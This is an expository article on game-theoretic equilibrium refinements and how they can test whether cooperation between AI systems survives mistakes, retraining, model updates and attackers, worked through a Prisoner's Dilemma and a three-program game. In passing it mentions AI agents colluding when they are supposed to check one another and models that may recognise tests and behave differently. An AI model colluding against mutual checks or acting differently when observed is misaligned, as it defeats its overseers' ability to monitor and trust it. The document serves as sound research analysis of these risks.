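# Equilibrium refinements as tests of whether cooperation between AI systems will last

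## Games, equilibria and cooperation: the background

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. Its main tool is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Many games have several equilibria, and players would have reason to abandon some of them after a small mistake or a slight change in payoffs. Since the 1960s, game theorists have developed stricter conditions, called refinements, to rule out implausible or fragile equilibria. Refinements can help assess whether cooperation between two AI systems would survive a software fault or a round of retraining.

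Designing each AI system carefully does not guarantee that the systems will cooperate in the first place. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level (2 each if they tie). When both pick 7, each earns 9. But an agent that drops to 6 earns 10, and once both are at 6, each gains by dropping to 5, and so on down. In the only equilibrium, both agents pick 0 and earn 2. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small compared with what is at stake, yet both agents still pick 0 in the only equilibrium.

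Cooperation in this sense means only that the players reach an outcome they both prefer. It may harm other people, as collusion between pricing algorithms harms customers. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), mutual cooperation represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another. Someone who wants to break up a cooperative arrangement needs to know how robust it is as much as someone who wants to keep it.

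### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The values here are from Duclaux and colleagues: T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

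| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing the game. In a single round there are just two, cooperate and defect. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each. The probabilities can describe how a player randomizes or, equally well, as van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, what the other players expect. If a developer ships one program to two-thirds of its customers and another to the rest, it is playing a mixed strategy from the point of view of anyone who meets a random customer.

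A *best reply* is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other, given what the opponent does. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it earns more against everything the opponent might do. It *weakly dominates* the other if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. The difference between strict and weak dominance matters a great deal when programs play the game.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Each player's strategy is therefore a best reply to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may mix, meaning choose among their strategies at random. In a *strict equilibrium*, any player who changes alone ends up worse off. Many games have no strict equilibrium, and those that exist never involve mixing, because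 every strategy in an equilibrium mixture must be a best reply, so the player could switch to any one of them without loss.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The gain is 1 in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. A player who cooperates with probability *x* earns *x* less than one who defects, whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed. It is also strict, since a player who switches to cooperation while the other defects gets −1 instead of 0.

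### Why refinements cannot rescue single-shot cooperation

A refinement is a condition stronger than Nash equilibrium, so it can only narrow the set of Nash equilibria. The single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so no refinement can select cooperation.

Refinements do not rule out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it is a strict equilibrium. Kajii and Morris (2019) write in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* that strict equilibria "survive all the usual refinements". The qualifier "usual" matters, because they also cite a 1989 result by Ariel Rubinstein that a strict equilibrium can fail if the players fall slightly short of common knowledge of the payoffs. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the payoffs, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. But mutual defection survives this test too, since defecting is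 the best reply to any belief about the other player. Defection also still dominates if every number in the payoff table is off by less than one half.

One argument for cooperating doesn't require changing the payoffs, and it is especially strong for software. Suppose an AI system plays against a copy of itself. The copy will very probably make the same choice as the original, which seems to favor cooperating. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace this reasoning to evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. Causal decision theory considers only what the act causes, and recommends defecting. Philosophers have disagreed about the two theories since Robert Nozick set out the conflict in 1969. The definition of Nash equilibrium takes the causal view, because it holds the opponent's strategy fixed while one player changes strategy. That assumption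 is open to question when both players are instances of one model, and equilibrium refinements rely on it too.

Within the standard theory, then, cooperation first needs a different game. Van Damme defines a noncooperative game as one in which no outside mechanism enforces agreements, and there are several ways to alter that situation or to enrich what the players can do in it:

- Repetition lets a player answer today's defection with defection tomorrow.
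- Readable programs let each side make its action depend on the code that the other side has submitted.
- A mediator can play on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, and defect against anyone who does not.
- A binding contract can attach a penalty to defection that exceeds the gain of 1.

Each of these changes creates equilibria that the original game lacks, and the refinements are useful only once there are several equilibria to choose from. The simplest example is a game between programs that can read each other's code.

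### The three-program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. The programs may read each other's code before they act. The players are the people or companies that submit the programs, so ordinary game theory applies to their choice of program. Suppose only three programs are available. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

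Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that is going to defect, and that it does cooperate with another DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself, and defects against DefectBot, provided it can search through long enough proofs. These results determine the row player's payoffs.

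| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The four numbers at the upper left are the original Prisoner's Dilemma. With the last column added, defection is no longer dominant, because DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot but 0 against DupocBot, where CooperateBot would have earned 2. DupocBot now weakly dominates CooperateBot, since it earns 1 more against DefectBot and the same against the other two programs.

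To find the equilibria, let *c*, *d* and *p* be the probabilities with which the opponent submits CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. They add up to 1. The expected payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2*c* − *d* + 2*p*
- DefectBot: 3*c*
- DupocBot: 2*c* + 2*p*

In the first case, neither player ever submits DefectBot, so *d* = 0. CooperateBot and DupocBot then both earn 2, whatever the proportions. DefectBot would earn 3*c*, which is more than 2 only if *c* is above 2/3. So if each player mixes CooperateBot and DupocBot, with CooperateBot's probability at most 2/3, neither can gain by changing, and the pair of mixtures is an equilibrium. For instance, DefectBot would earn only 1.5 against an even mixture. Against an opponent who submits CooperateBot nine times in ten, it would earn 2.7, so a player would gain by switching to it.

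Now suppose that one player, Alice, submits DefectBot with some positive probability *d*. Her opponent Bob then earns exactly *d* more with DupocBot than with CooperateBot, so he never submits CooperateBot. With no CooperateBot to exploit, Alice earns 0 with DefectBot. She would earn 2*p* with DupocBot, where *p* is now the probability that Bob submits DupocBot. Alice can use DefectBot in equilibrium only if no other program earns her more, so *p* must be 0. Bob therefore submits DefectBot for certain. By the same argument with the names exchanged, Alice does too.

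DefectBot appears in only one equilibrium, where both players submit it with certainty. This equilibrium is isolated, meaning that no other equilibrium is nearby. All the other equilibria form one connected piece, which game theorists call a *component*. Each player's probability of submitting CooperateBot can be anything from 0 to 2/3, whatever the other player's is, so the component is a square. At every point in it, both players cooperate with certainty and earn 2.

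At the edge of the square, where an opponent submits CooperateBot with probability exactly 2/3, DefectBot also earns 2. A player who starts using DefectBot there earns no less, but the second half of the derivation shows that the result is not an equilibrium, because the opponent's CooperateBot is no longer a best reply.

Duclaux and colleagues enumerated the equilibria for a larger library of eight programs that includes these three. The mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot reappears as a corner of the fully cooperative component, and in every equilibrium of that component each player uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The larger library also has an equilibrium without DupocBot, in which mutual cooperation occurs with probability 11/18 and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. Conclusions about a program game with one library may not hold for a larger one, which can have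 new equilibria.

### Why several equilibria create a need for refinements

One argument for Nash equilibrium assumes that a theory prescribes a strategy for every player and that all the players know the theory. If the prescribed strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player has a reason to deviate. Van Damme points out that the argument also assumes a unique recommendation, which the theory lacks when a game has several equilibria. In the three-program game, which equilibrium is played makes the difference between earning 2 and earning 0.

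Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when better programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the underlying game in which the players do not randomize remains an equilibrium when they submit programs instead. If both players submit DefectBot, which defects whatever code it faces, neither can get more than 0 by switching to another program.

The equilibria in the cooperative component also differ in how strongly they deter defection, even though their payoffs are the same. If both players always submit DupocBot, a player who switches to DefectBot drops from 2 to 0. If both submit CooperateBot with probability 2/3, the same switch leaves the player's payoff unchanged, and any increase in that probability would make the switch profitable. Nash equilibrium does not distinguish between these situations, although the difference is crucial to anyone relying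 on the cooperation.

In the single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, strictness was the only test needed, but the three-program game has no strict equilibrium. A player using DefectBot against DefectBot can switch to DupocBot and still earn 0, and a player using DupocBot against DupocBot can switch to CooperateBot and still earn 2. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation therefore both depend partly on ties, and finer tests are needed to determine which ties are harmless.

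Reinhard Selten showed in 1965 why some equilibria deserve suspicion. In a version of the example that van Damme discusses, a firm decides whether to enter a market that another firm owns. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the owner earns 3. If it enters, the owner can give way, which leaves the entrant with 3 and the owner with 1, or fight, which leaves both with 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm stays out because the owner plans to fight. But if the firm did enter, the owner would earn more by giving way. Planning to fight does the owner no harm only as long as the firm stays out, so giving way weakly dominates fighting.

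It might be enough to delete weakly dominated strategies repeatedly until none remain. With the three programs, we first delete CooperateBot, because DupocBot weakly dominates it. DefectBot then earns 0 against both remaining programs, while DupocBot earns 0 against DefectBot and 2 against itself. So we delete DefectBot too, and both players submit DupocBot and cooperate.

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give good reasons to distrust deleting strategies in rounds. They construct a small game in which the order of deletion decides the outcome, with one order leading to payoffs of 2 and 0 and another to payoffs of 1 and 0. The order does not matter for the three programs, but a second objection applies to them. Deleting in rounds assumes that strategies removed early are far less likely to be played than strategies removed late. DefectBot's only advantage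 is the payoff of 3 it gets against CooperateBot. Whether a player can disregard that advantage depends on how often CooperateBot is played by accident compared with DupocBot, and the deletion procedure assumes the answer.

Hillas and Kohlberg also separate refinement from *selection*, which means predicting which of several sound equilibria the players will reach. In their example, two players get 10 each if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. The equilibrium where each gets 1 is fully self-enforcing, because a player who deviates alone gets 0, so a refinement should not remove it. For the same reason, a cooperative equilibrium and mutual defection may both pass the same refinement.

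The main refinements appeared over about two decades. Selten's 1965 article required the players' plans to remain an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be played as a separate game. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed the evolutionarily stable strategy for biology, where natural selection takes the place of reasoning. In 1975, Selten introduced perfect equilibrium, which allows for small mistakes. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium of 1978 put further conditions on those mistakes. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens considered sets of equilibria instead of single ones, as well as small changes in the payoffs. Van Damme, who surveyed most of this work, found that the requirements behind these concepts easily conflict, and expected the search for a universal concept to continue.

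## Stating what the cooperation has to survive

Nobody can test whether cooperation between two AI systems is robust until someone specifies what might go wrong, how badly, and what should still hold afterwards. Researchers who study programs that read each other's code have mostly not specified these things. The earliest such programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so an extra space in the opponent's code was enough to make them defect. Later researchers looked for programs that cooperate despite such trivial differences, and called them robust. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote *Robust Program Equilibrium*, told Daniel Filan in the February 2026 podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that robustness here is "some sort of intuitive notion" and not a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. A game theorist who came to his conference poster had found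 the lack of a formal definition strange.

A formal version would have to settle which changes to a program count as harmless, and Oesterheld thinks the answer probably depends on the game. It would also have to settle how to respond to an opponent that defects 5% more often than it should. In the three-program game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so an opponent that defects 5% of the time gains 0.05 if the other player keeps cooperating. Defecting against it 1.7% of the time wipes out that gain. Defecting every time also does, and cuts the opponent's payoff from 2 to −0.95. Any rate in between would deter it too, so deterrence alone doesn't determine how often to defect. If the 5% was an accident, defecting every time would end the cooperation needlessly.

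*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) provides a useful pattern for a testable claim. It keeps the agents, their objectives and the task fixed, changes one deployment rule, and attributes any change in behavior to that rule. Any approval of a rule is provisional, applies to one context and one population of models, and lists the remaining risks. In the experiments, three agents contribute to a shared target, and a rule decides who is eliminated if they fall short. With gemini-3-pro, the fewest agents were eliminated when the rule targeted the richest one. With the other six models, the safest rule eliminated nobody until the final round. A claim that doesn't specify the model population could therefore hold for some models but not others.

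For the three-program game, anyone can use arithmetic to check a claim of this kind, such as "If both players intend to submit DupocBot, and each submits one of the other two programs by mistake up to 10% of the time, neither can gain by intending to submit something else."

### Turning threats into disturbances

An agent that means to cooperate may defect because of a software fault. Game theorists model this as a tremble, a small probability that a player plays a strategy it did not intend. Experimenters can also add trembles on purpose. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses agents running on the language model Gemma-3-12B and flips each intended action with probability 10%. A partner that sees a defection cannot tell whether the agent meant it.

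When an observation is misread, the action is correct but the other side's record of it is wrong. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes a common source of such errors, software tools that return incomplete, outdated or wrong outputs, and how the errors spread to later decisions. A model of the situation therefore has to separate what an agent intended, what the others saw, and what happened. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) inverted some of the actions of language models in a repeated Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others join in. The agents chose to cooperate less as more actions were inverted, but the inversions themselves directly caused most of the sharp fall in success. Someone who looked only at the results would have attributed that fall to the agents' choices.

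Retraining may change an agent's objective, which in a game means changing its payoffs. From outside, a changed objective can look just like a tremble. But a player that slipped once will probably play as intended next time, whereas one with a different objective will probably deviate again. *Equilibrium Refinements* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a 1988 analysis by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine that treats unexpected moves as signs of unusual preferences.

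A new model version resembles a newcomer in a population of existing strategies, and it may behave very differently from the version it replaces. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models. The provider explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. Newcomers need a separate test because, as *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) explains, perfect equilibrium considers a single deviating agent, too small to affect the population. Evolutionary stability considers a small group that deviates together and makes up a real share of the population.

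If a developer updates every copy of a model at once, the changes are correlated. Most refinements assume that players tremble independently, an assumption that Wolitzky calls restrictive when discussing sequential equilibrium, a close relative of perfect equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg quote an example in which two players who attended the same "school" may have similar dispositions, and copies of one model have had identical schooling. Suppose a service needs at least half of its 100 agents to cooperate, and each agent has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it defect. The service will practically never fail if the faults are independent, but it will fail 1% of the time if one fault affects all the agents together. Evolutionary stability does not help either, because a universal update leaves no old versions for the new one to compete with.

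An attacker will look for the disturbance that does the most damage. A low average error rate therefore gives little assurance if the attacker can decide when the errors happen and which agent makes them.

This list of threats is not exhaustive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists seven risk factors for groups of AI agents. Two of them, selection pressures and multi-agent security, correspond roughly to the threats from newcomers and attackers. Another, network effects, depends on how many agents are connected and in what pattern, and has no counterpart in a test of a two-player equilibrium.

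### Four choices that decide how much a test proves

**Some mistakes or every mistake.** Perfect equilibrium requires a strategy to remain a best reply against one suitable pattern of ever-rarer mistakes. According to *S Equilibrium* (2023), virtually all refinements share this form. The stronger requirement is that the strategy remain a best reply against every such pattern. Equilibria that satisfy it are called *truly perfect*, and all strict equilibria qualify, but some games have no truly perfect equilibrium at all. Wolitzky gives this example, with the row player's payoff first:

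| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Up is always best for the row player, and the column player then earns 2 with either Left or Right. Left is better for the column player if the row player slips to Middle more often than to Down, and Right is better if slips to Down are more common. No strategy for the column player, including a mixed one, is best in both cases.

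A result about vanishing mistakes doesn't give an error rate below which the equilibrium is safe. *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Acar and Meir, 2020) defines an alternative with a stated bound ε on the error rate, the *ε-robust equilibrium*. Each player's strategy must be a best reply whenever every opponent plays as intended with probability above 1 − ε, whatever the opponents do the rest of the time. Acar and Meir prove that any such equilibrium is also truly perfect.

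The claim about DupocBot and 10% errors has this form. DupocBot weakly dominates CooperateBot, so only DefectBot could earn more. With *c* and *p* again the opponent's probabilities of submitting CooperateBot and DupocBot, DefectBot earns more only if 3*c* > 2*c* + 2*p*, or *c* > 2*p*. That cannot happen if *p* is at least 1/3. Mutual DupocBot is therefore ε-robust with ε = 2/3, so the claim is true by a wide margin. It holds even if an attacker chooses which wrong programs are submitted, as long as this happens no more than two-thirds of the time.

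The same threshold also helps show whether cooperation survives hidden changes of objective. Wolitzky reports a 1997 result by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris about players whose payoffs are almost certainly the stated ones, but may differ in ways that only some players know. In a two-player game, an equilibrium survives all small uncertainty of this kind if, for some *p* below 1/2, each strategy is a best reply to any belief that gives the other's strategy a probability of at least *p*. DupocBot meets this condition with *p* = 1/3.

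Errors can do a lot of damage even when they don't change the players' incentives. If each player submits DefectBot by mistake 10% of the time, cooperation fails in 19% of games, even though neither player has a reason to change its plan. The damage also depends on the rules. Chen simulated players that follow a cooperative equilibrium but tremble 10% of the time. Results were unsafe 4% of the time when the rule eliminated the poorest agent and 79% of the time when it eliminated one at random. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which tested actual language models, noise degraded cooperative equilibria by an average of 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

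**One strategy profile or a set.** A strategy profile specifies one strategy for each player. In Wolitzky's example, neither Up with Left nor Up with Right survives every pattern of slips, but the set of both does, because at least one of them survives each pattern. Hillas and Kohlberg defend sets as solutions by arguing that players often don't need a precise expectation of what the others will do, although they admit that their understanding of the issue is incomplete. A guarantee for a set is weaker than one for a single profile, because play may move from one member to another. Here that would matter to the row player, who earns 3 in one profile and 2 in the other.

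Cooperation can continue as an outcome while the strategies that sustain it disappear. In the three-program game, the players could gradually replace DupocBot with CooperateBot until a player could gain by defecting, and anyone who monitored only their actions would not notice the change. A customer who needs the service today may only need the outcome to survive, but anyone relying on it for longer also needs the strategies that deter defection to survive.

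### Matching threats to tests

The table lists the main test for each threat.

| Threat | Disturbance | Test | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | A small chance of playing an unintended strategy | Perfect or proper equilibrium for some mistakes, stable sets for every small mistake | Players err independently, and errors are vanishingly rare |
| Misread observation | False information about the other's action | Equilibrium of a repeated game that includes the errors | The model correctly describes what each agent sees and how often it is wrong |
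| Changed objective | A small change in payoffs | Index of the component | All players know the new payoffs |
| New model version | A small share of newcomers | Evolutionary stability | Newcomers are rare, agents meet at random, and higher payoffs lead to growth |
| All copies updated at once | The same change in every player | No standard refinement; analyze the new game afresh | Someone knows what the update changed |
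| Attacker | The most damaging change available | ε-robust equilibrium | The attacker cannot exceed the stated limit |

The tests for mistakes and changed payoffs can establish that an equilibrium exists near the old one, but not that agents will find it. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a theorem under which repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support any outcome that all the players strictly prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. But in experiments with six language models, contracts scored 0.80 and the weaker of two reputation systems scored 0.23, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). Recovery after a shock also has to be measured separately. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared people with language models in managing a shared stock of apple trees. Human groups were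 consistently more resilient to disruptions, and the models depended heavily on exchanging messages to recover.

Some disturbances leave the game unchanged, so no test in the table can detect them. For example, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change any best reply or equilibrium. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) scaled payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 for five commercial models. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. Wording can matter as much as scaling. In Chen's experiments with gpt-5.1, stating in the rule which agent would bear the loss raised targeted elimination from 22% to 81%, even though the payoffs were identical.

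### The objection to simple test games

These findings support a broader objection from Cecilia Elena Tilli, who argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is a poor guide to behavior in deployment. The games are too simple to generalize from, and models react to framing that has nothing to do with the incentives. The classic games are probably also in the models' training data. Current agents are not very strategic, so they may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their own goals, and a more capable successor might not cooperate. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) adds that earlier benchmarks covered only a narrow range of strategic situations and tended to neglect coordination failures.

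The objection affects the use of refinements on language models, but not the mathematics, which takes the game as given. Someone has to supply the strategies and payoffs, and a simple experiment may get both wrong. If it does, even a correct proof about the resulting game would be weak evidence about the deployed agents.

Tilli proposes studying, across many tasks, the properties that make agents cooperate, such as whether they keep commitments that put them at a disadvantage or how easily others can exploit them. Researchers would then use simulated games to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. A robustness claim can be tested in the same way if it includes a predicted level of cooperation at a given error rate. An experimenter can introduce errors at that rate and count how often the agents still cooperate.

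## Testing against small mistakes: perfect and proper equilibrium

Reinhard Selten's 1975 test rests on the idea that even very careful players sometimes make mistakes. He modeled this by giving every strategy in a game a minimum probability above zero, which can differ between strategies and between players. In this *perturbed game*, the players still choose as well as they can, but each sometimes plays every strategy available to them. A *perfect equilibrium* of the original game is a limit of Nash equilibria of perturbed games as all the minimums shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one.

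An equilibrium counts as perfect if it passes the test for just one suitable sequence of perturbed games, as Marchesi and Gatti (2021) make explicit in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, gives an equivalent condition that is easier to use. Under this condition, an equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of strategy profiles converges to it, where everyone plays every strategy with positive probability and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every profile in the sequence.

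### A shortcut for two players

An equilibrium of a two-player game is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy, as Miltersen (2008) notes in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*. We can therefore check whether such an equilibrium is perfect without searching for trembles.

If strategy A weakly dominates strategy B, an opponent who trembles will sometimes play a strategy against which A earns more, so B is not a best reply. Conversely, suppose that nothing weakly dominates a player's equilibrium strategy. That strategy is then a best reply both to the opponent's equilibrium strategy and to some mixture in which the opponent uses every available strategy. If the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy almost always and the mixture the rest of the time, the player's strategy is therefore still a best reply, however small the share of mistakes. The argument can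 fail with three players, because the mixture might require two opponents to make their mistakes together, and Selten's players tremble independently.

In the three-program game, DupocBot weakly dominates CooperateBot and any mixture of the two, since moving probability from CooperateBot to DupocBot never lowers a player's payoff. In the square of cooperative equilibria, only the corner where both players always submit DupocBot is perfect.

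Mutual defection is perfect as well. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, where the other two programs earn 2, so no program or mixture of programs dominates it. The trembles that support it are easy to write down. Suppose each player intends to submit DefectBot, but submits CooperateBot with probability 3*e* and DupocBot with probability *e*, where *e* is small. The expected payoffs against such an opponent are:

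- DefectBot: 3 × 3*e* = 9*e*
- DupocBot: 2 × 3*e* + 2 × *e* = 8*e*
- CooperateBot: 8*e* − (1 − 4*e*) = 12*e* − 1

DefectBot is the best reply for every small *e*, so mutual defection passes the test. But if the other player mistakenly chooses CooperateBot and DupocBot with probability *e* each, DefectBot earns 3*e* and DupocBot earns 4*e*, so a player who expects these mistakes should switch from DefectBot. DefectBot does better than DupocBot only when mistaken CooperateBots are more than twice as common as mistaken DupocBots.

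Mutual DupocBot doesn't depend on the pattern in this way, because it survives every small tremble. But Selten's test doesn't distinguish it from mutual defection, since both pass. If a cooperative arrangement between two AI systems is "trembling-hand perfect", it can withstand some kind of rare mistake, but perhaps not the kind the systems make.

### Programs that nobody would submit

The set of perfect equilibria can also depend on strategies that no sensible player would use. If the library contains only DefectBot and DupocBot, DefectBot earns 0 against either of them, while DupocBot earns 0 against DefectBot and 2 against itself. DupocBot weakly dominates DefectBot, so mutual defection is an equilibrium but not a perfect one.

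We can now add a version of CooperateBot that charges its owner a fee of 0.1 every time it runs. It earns 1.9 against itself, −1.1 against DefectBot and 1.9 against DupocBot. DupocBot earns more in all three cases, so it strictly dominates the new bot. But DefectBot earns 3 against the new bot while DupocBot earns only 2, so DupocBot no longer dominates DefectBot, and mutual defection is now a perfect equilibrium.

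This happens because, as Hillas and Kohlberg explain, strategies that the players are certain not to use still matter for breaking ties. DefectBot and DupocBot do equally well against DefectBot, so which one is better depends on the players' rare mistakes. This makes the test hard to apply in practice, because someone has to choose which programs the library contains. An analyst who leaves out an obviously bad program may conclude that mutual defection is fragile, while a colleague who includes it may conclude the opposite.

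### Proper equilibrium

Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* (1978) requires worse mistakes to be far less likely than milder ones. A profile in which every player uses every strategy with positive probability is *ε-proper* if, whenever one of a player's strategies has a lower expected payoff than another against what the others are doing, the player uses the worse one at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε shrinks to zero. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium.

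This condition removes mutual defection from the three-program game. Let *c*, *d* and *p* again be the probabilities of CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot.

1. Every program has positive probability, so *d* is above zero. DupocBot earns *d* more than CooperateBot, so *c* is at most ε*p* for both players.
2. DefectBot earns 3*c*, which is now at most 3ε*p*. DupocBot earns at least 2*p*. Once ε is below 2/3, DupocBot earns more.
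3. DefectBot is therefore a mistake too, and *d* is also at most ε*p*.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, *p* is at least 1/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 0.01, each player submits DupocBot at least 98% of the time. As ε goes to 0, this probability goes to 1 for both players, so mutual DupocBot is the only proper equilibrium.

Proper equilibrium rules out the trembles that supported defection because they make the worse mistake more common. When the opponent will almost certainly submit DefectBot, a player loses almost nothing by submitting DupocBot by mistake but nearly 1 by submitting CooperateBot, and those trembles made CooperateBot three times as common as DupocBot. Adding the program with the 0.1 fee, or any other strictly dominated program, doesn't bring defection back. Such a program must earn less than 0 against a near-certain DefectBot, which is worse than DupocBot does, so it would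 have to be much rarer than DupocBot.

Real mistakes may not follow Myerson's rule. The rule is plausible if players put more effort into avoiding more harmful mistakes, as when a developer tests a release most thoroughly where a bug would do the most harm. But software faults don't generally become rarer because they are harmful. Changing one word turns DefectBot into CooperateBot, whereas turning it into DupocBot means adding a working proof search. Accidental CooperateBots could easily be more than twice as common as accidental DupocBots, and two developers stuck in mutual defection would then have no reason to leave it.

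The rule also depends only on which mistake lowers the payoff more, not on by how much. If the opponent submits DefectBot once in a million games, CooperateBot earns one-millionth less than DupocBot. Properness still requires developers to submit CooperateBot far less often than DupocBot, although hardly any developer would notice the difference in payoff.

### Mistakes at a single step and mistakes over a whole plan

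Each player in the three-program game moves only once, but most dealings between agents take several steps, which game theorists draw as a tree of decisions. A player can then tremble in two ways, by picking a wrong complete plan at the start or by slipping at one particular decision. Which kind of tremble we assume can determine which equilibria pass the test.

*Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina 2021) illustrates it with a game by Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen. Player 1 can quit, or can offer Player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 does best to quit, so in equilibrium Player 2 never guesses, and any planned guess is consistent with equilibrium. But if Player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing "not the ace" is worth about $981 and guessing "the ace" about $19, so weak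 dominance is enough to rule out guessing "the ace".

It isn't enough in a second version, where Player 1 may hand over the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. Guessing "the ace" is now the better plan if Player 1 pays for a wrong guess only when that guess is "the ace". No other plan dominates it, so it is part of a perfect equilibrium when the trembles are over complete plans. A single tremble can select a plan that contains both mistakes, making the offer and paying for a wrong guess. If Player 1 instead trembles separately at each decision, paying for a wrong guess remains unlikely even after a mistaken offer, so Player 2 should guess "not the ace".

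Selten's 1975 definition for game trees, now called *extensive-form perfect equilibrium*, uses separate trembles at each decision. This suits a fault that affects only one step, such as a corrupted message, better than it suits a wrongly deployed model version, which may make related errors at every later step.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* (1982) achieves much the same through beliefs. At every decision, a player has a belief about what has happened so far and must choose what is best given that belief and everyone's strategies. Even at decisions that the players never reach in equilibrium, the beliefs must be limits of those that ever-rarer mistakes would produce. Every extensive-form perfect equilibrium is sequential, and Hillas and Kohlberg report that the two coincide for almost all payoffs.

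Letting players tremble at each decision has the odd side effect that they must also allow for their own future mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a voting game by Jean-François Mertens in which two players agree on what the right decision is and vote on which of them should make it. If both vote for themselves, a coin toss settles it. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically. The only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies has both players voting for themselves and then deciding correctly. But in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium, at least one player is certain to vote for the other, because at least one of them is no less likely than the other to slip when deciding and so prefers to hand the decision over.

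Eric van Damme's *quasi-perfect equilibrium* of 1984 avoids this. Each player allows for the others' mistakes but assumes it will carry out its own later moves correctly. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium and never uses weakly dominated strategies. Mertens found it ironic that the "quasi" concept was far better than perfection itself. The choice between quasi-perfect and perfect equilibrium is less clear for AI agents, because an agent that knows it sometimes fails at a task has good reason to take that into account when deciding whether to delegate it.

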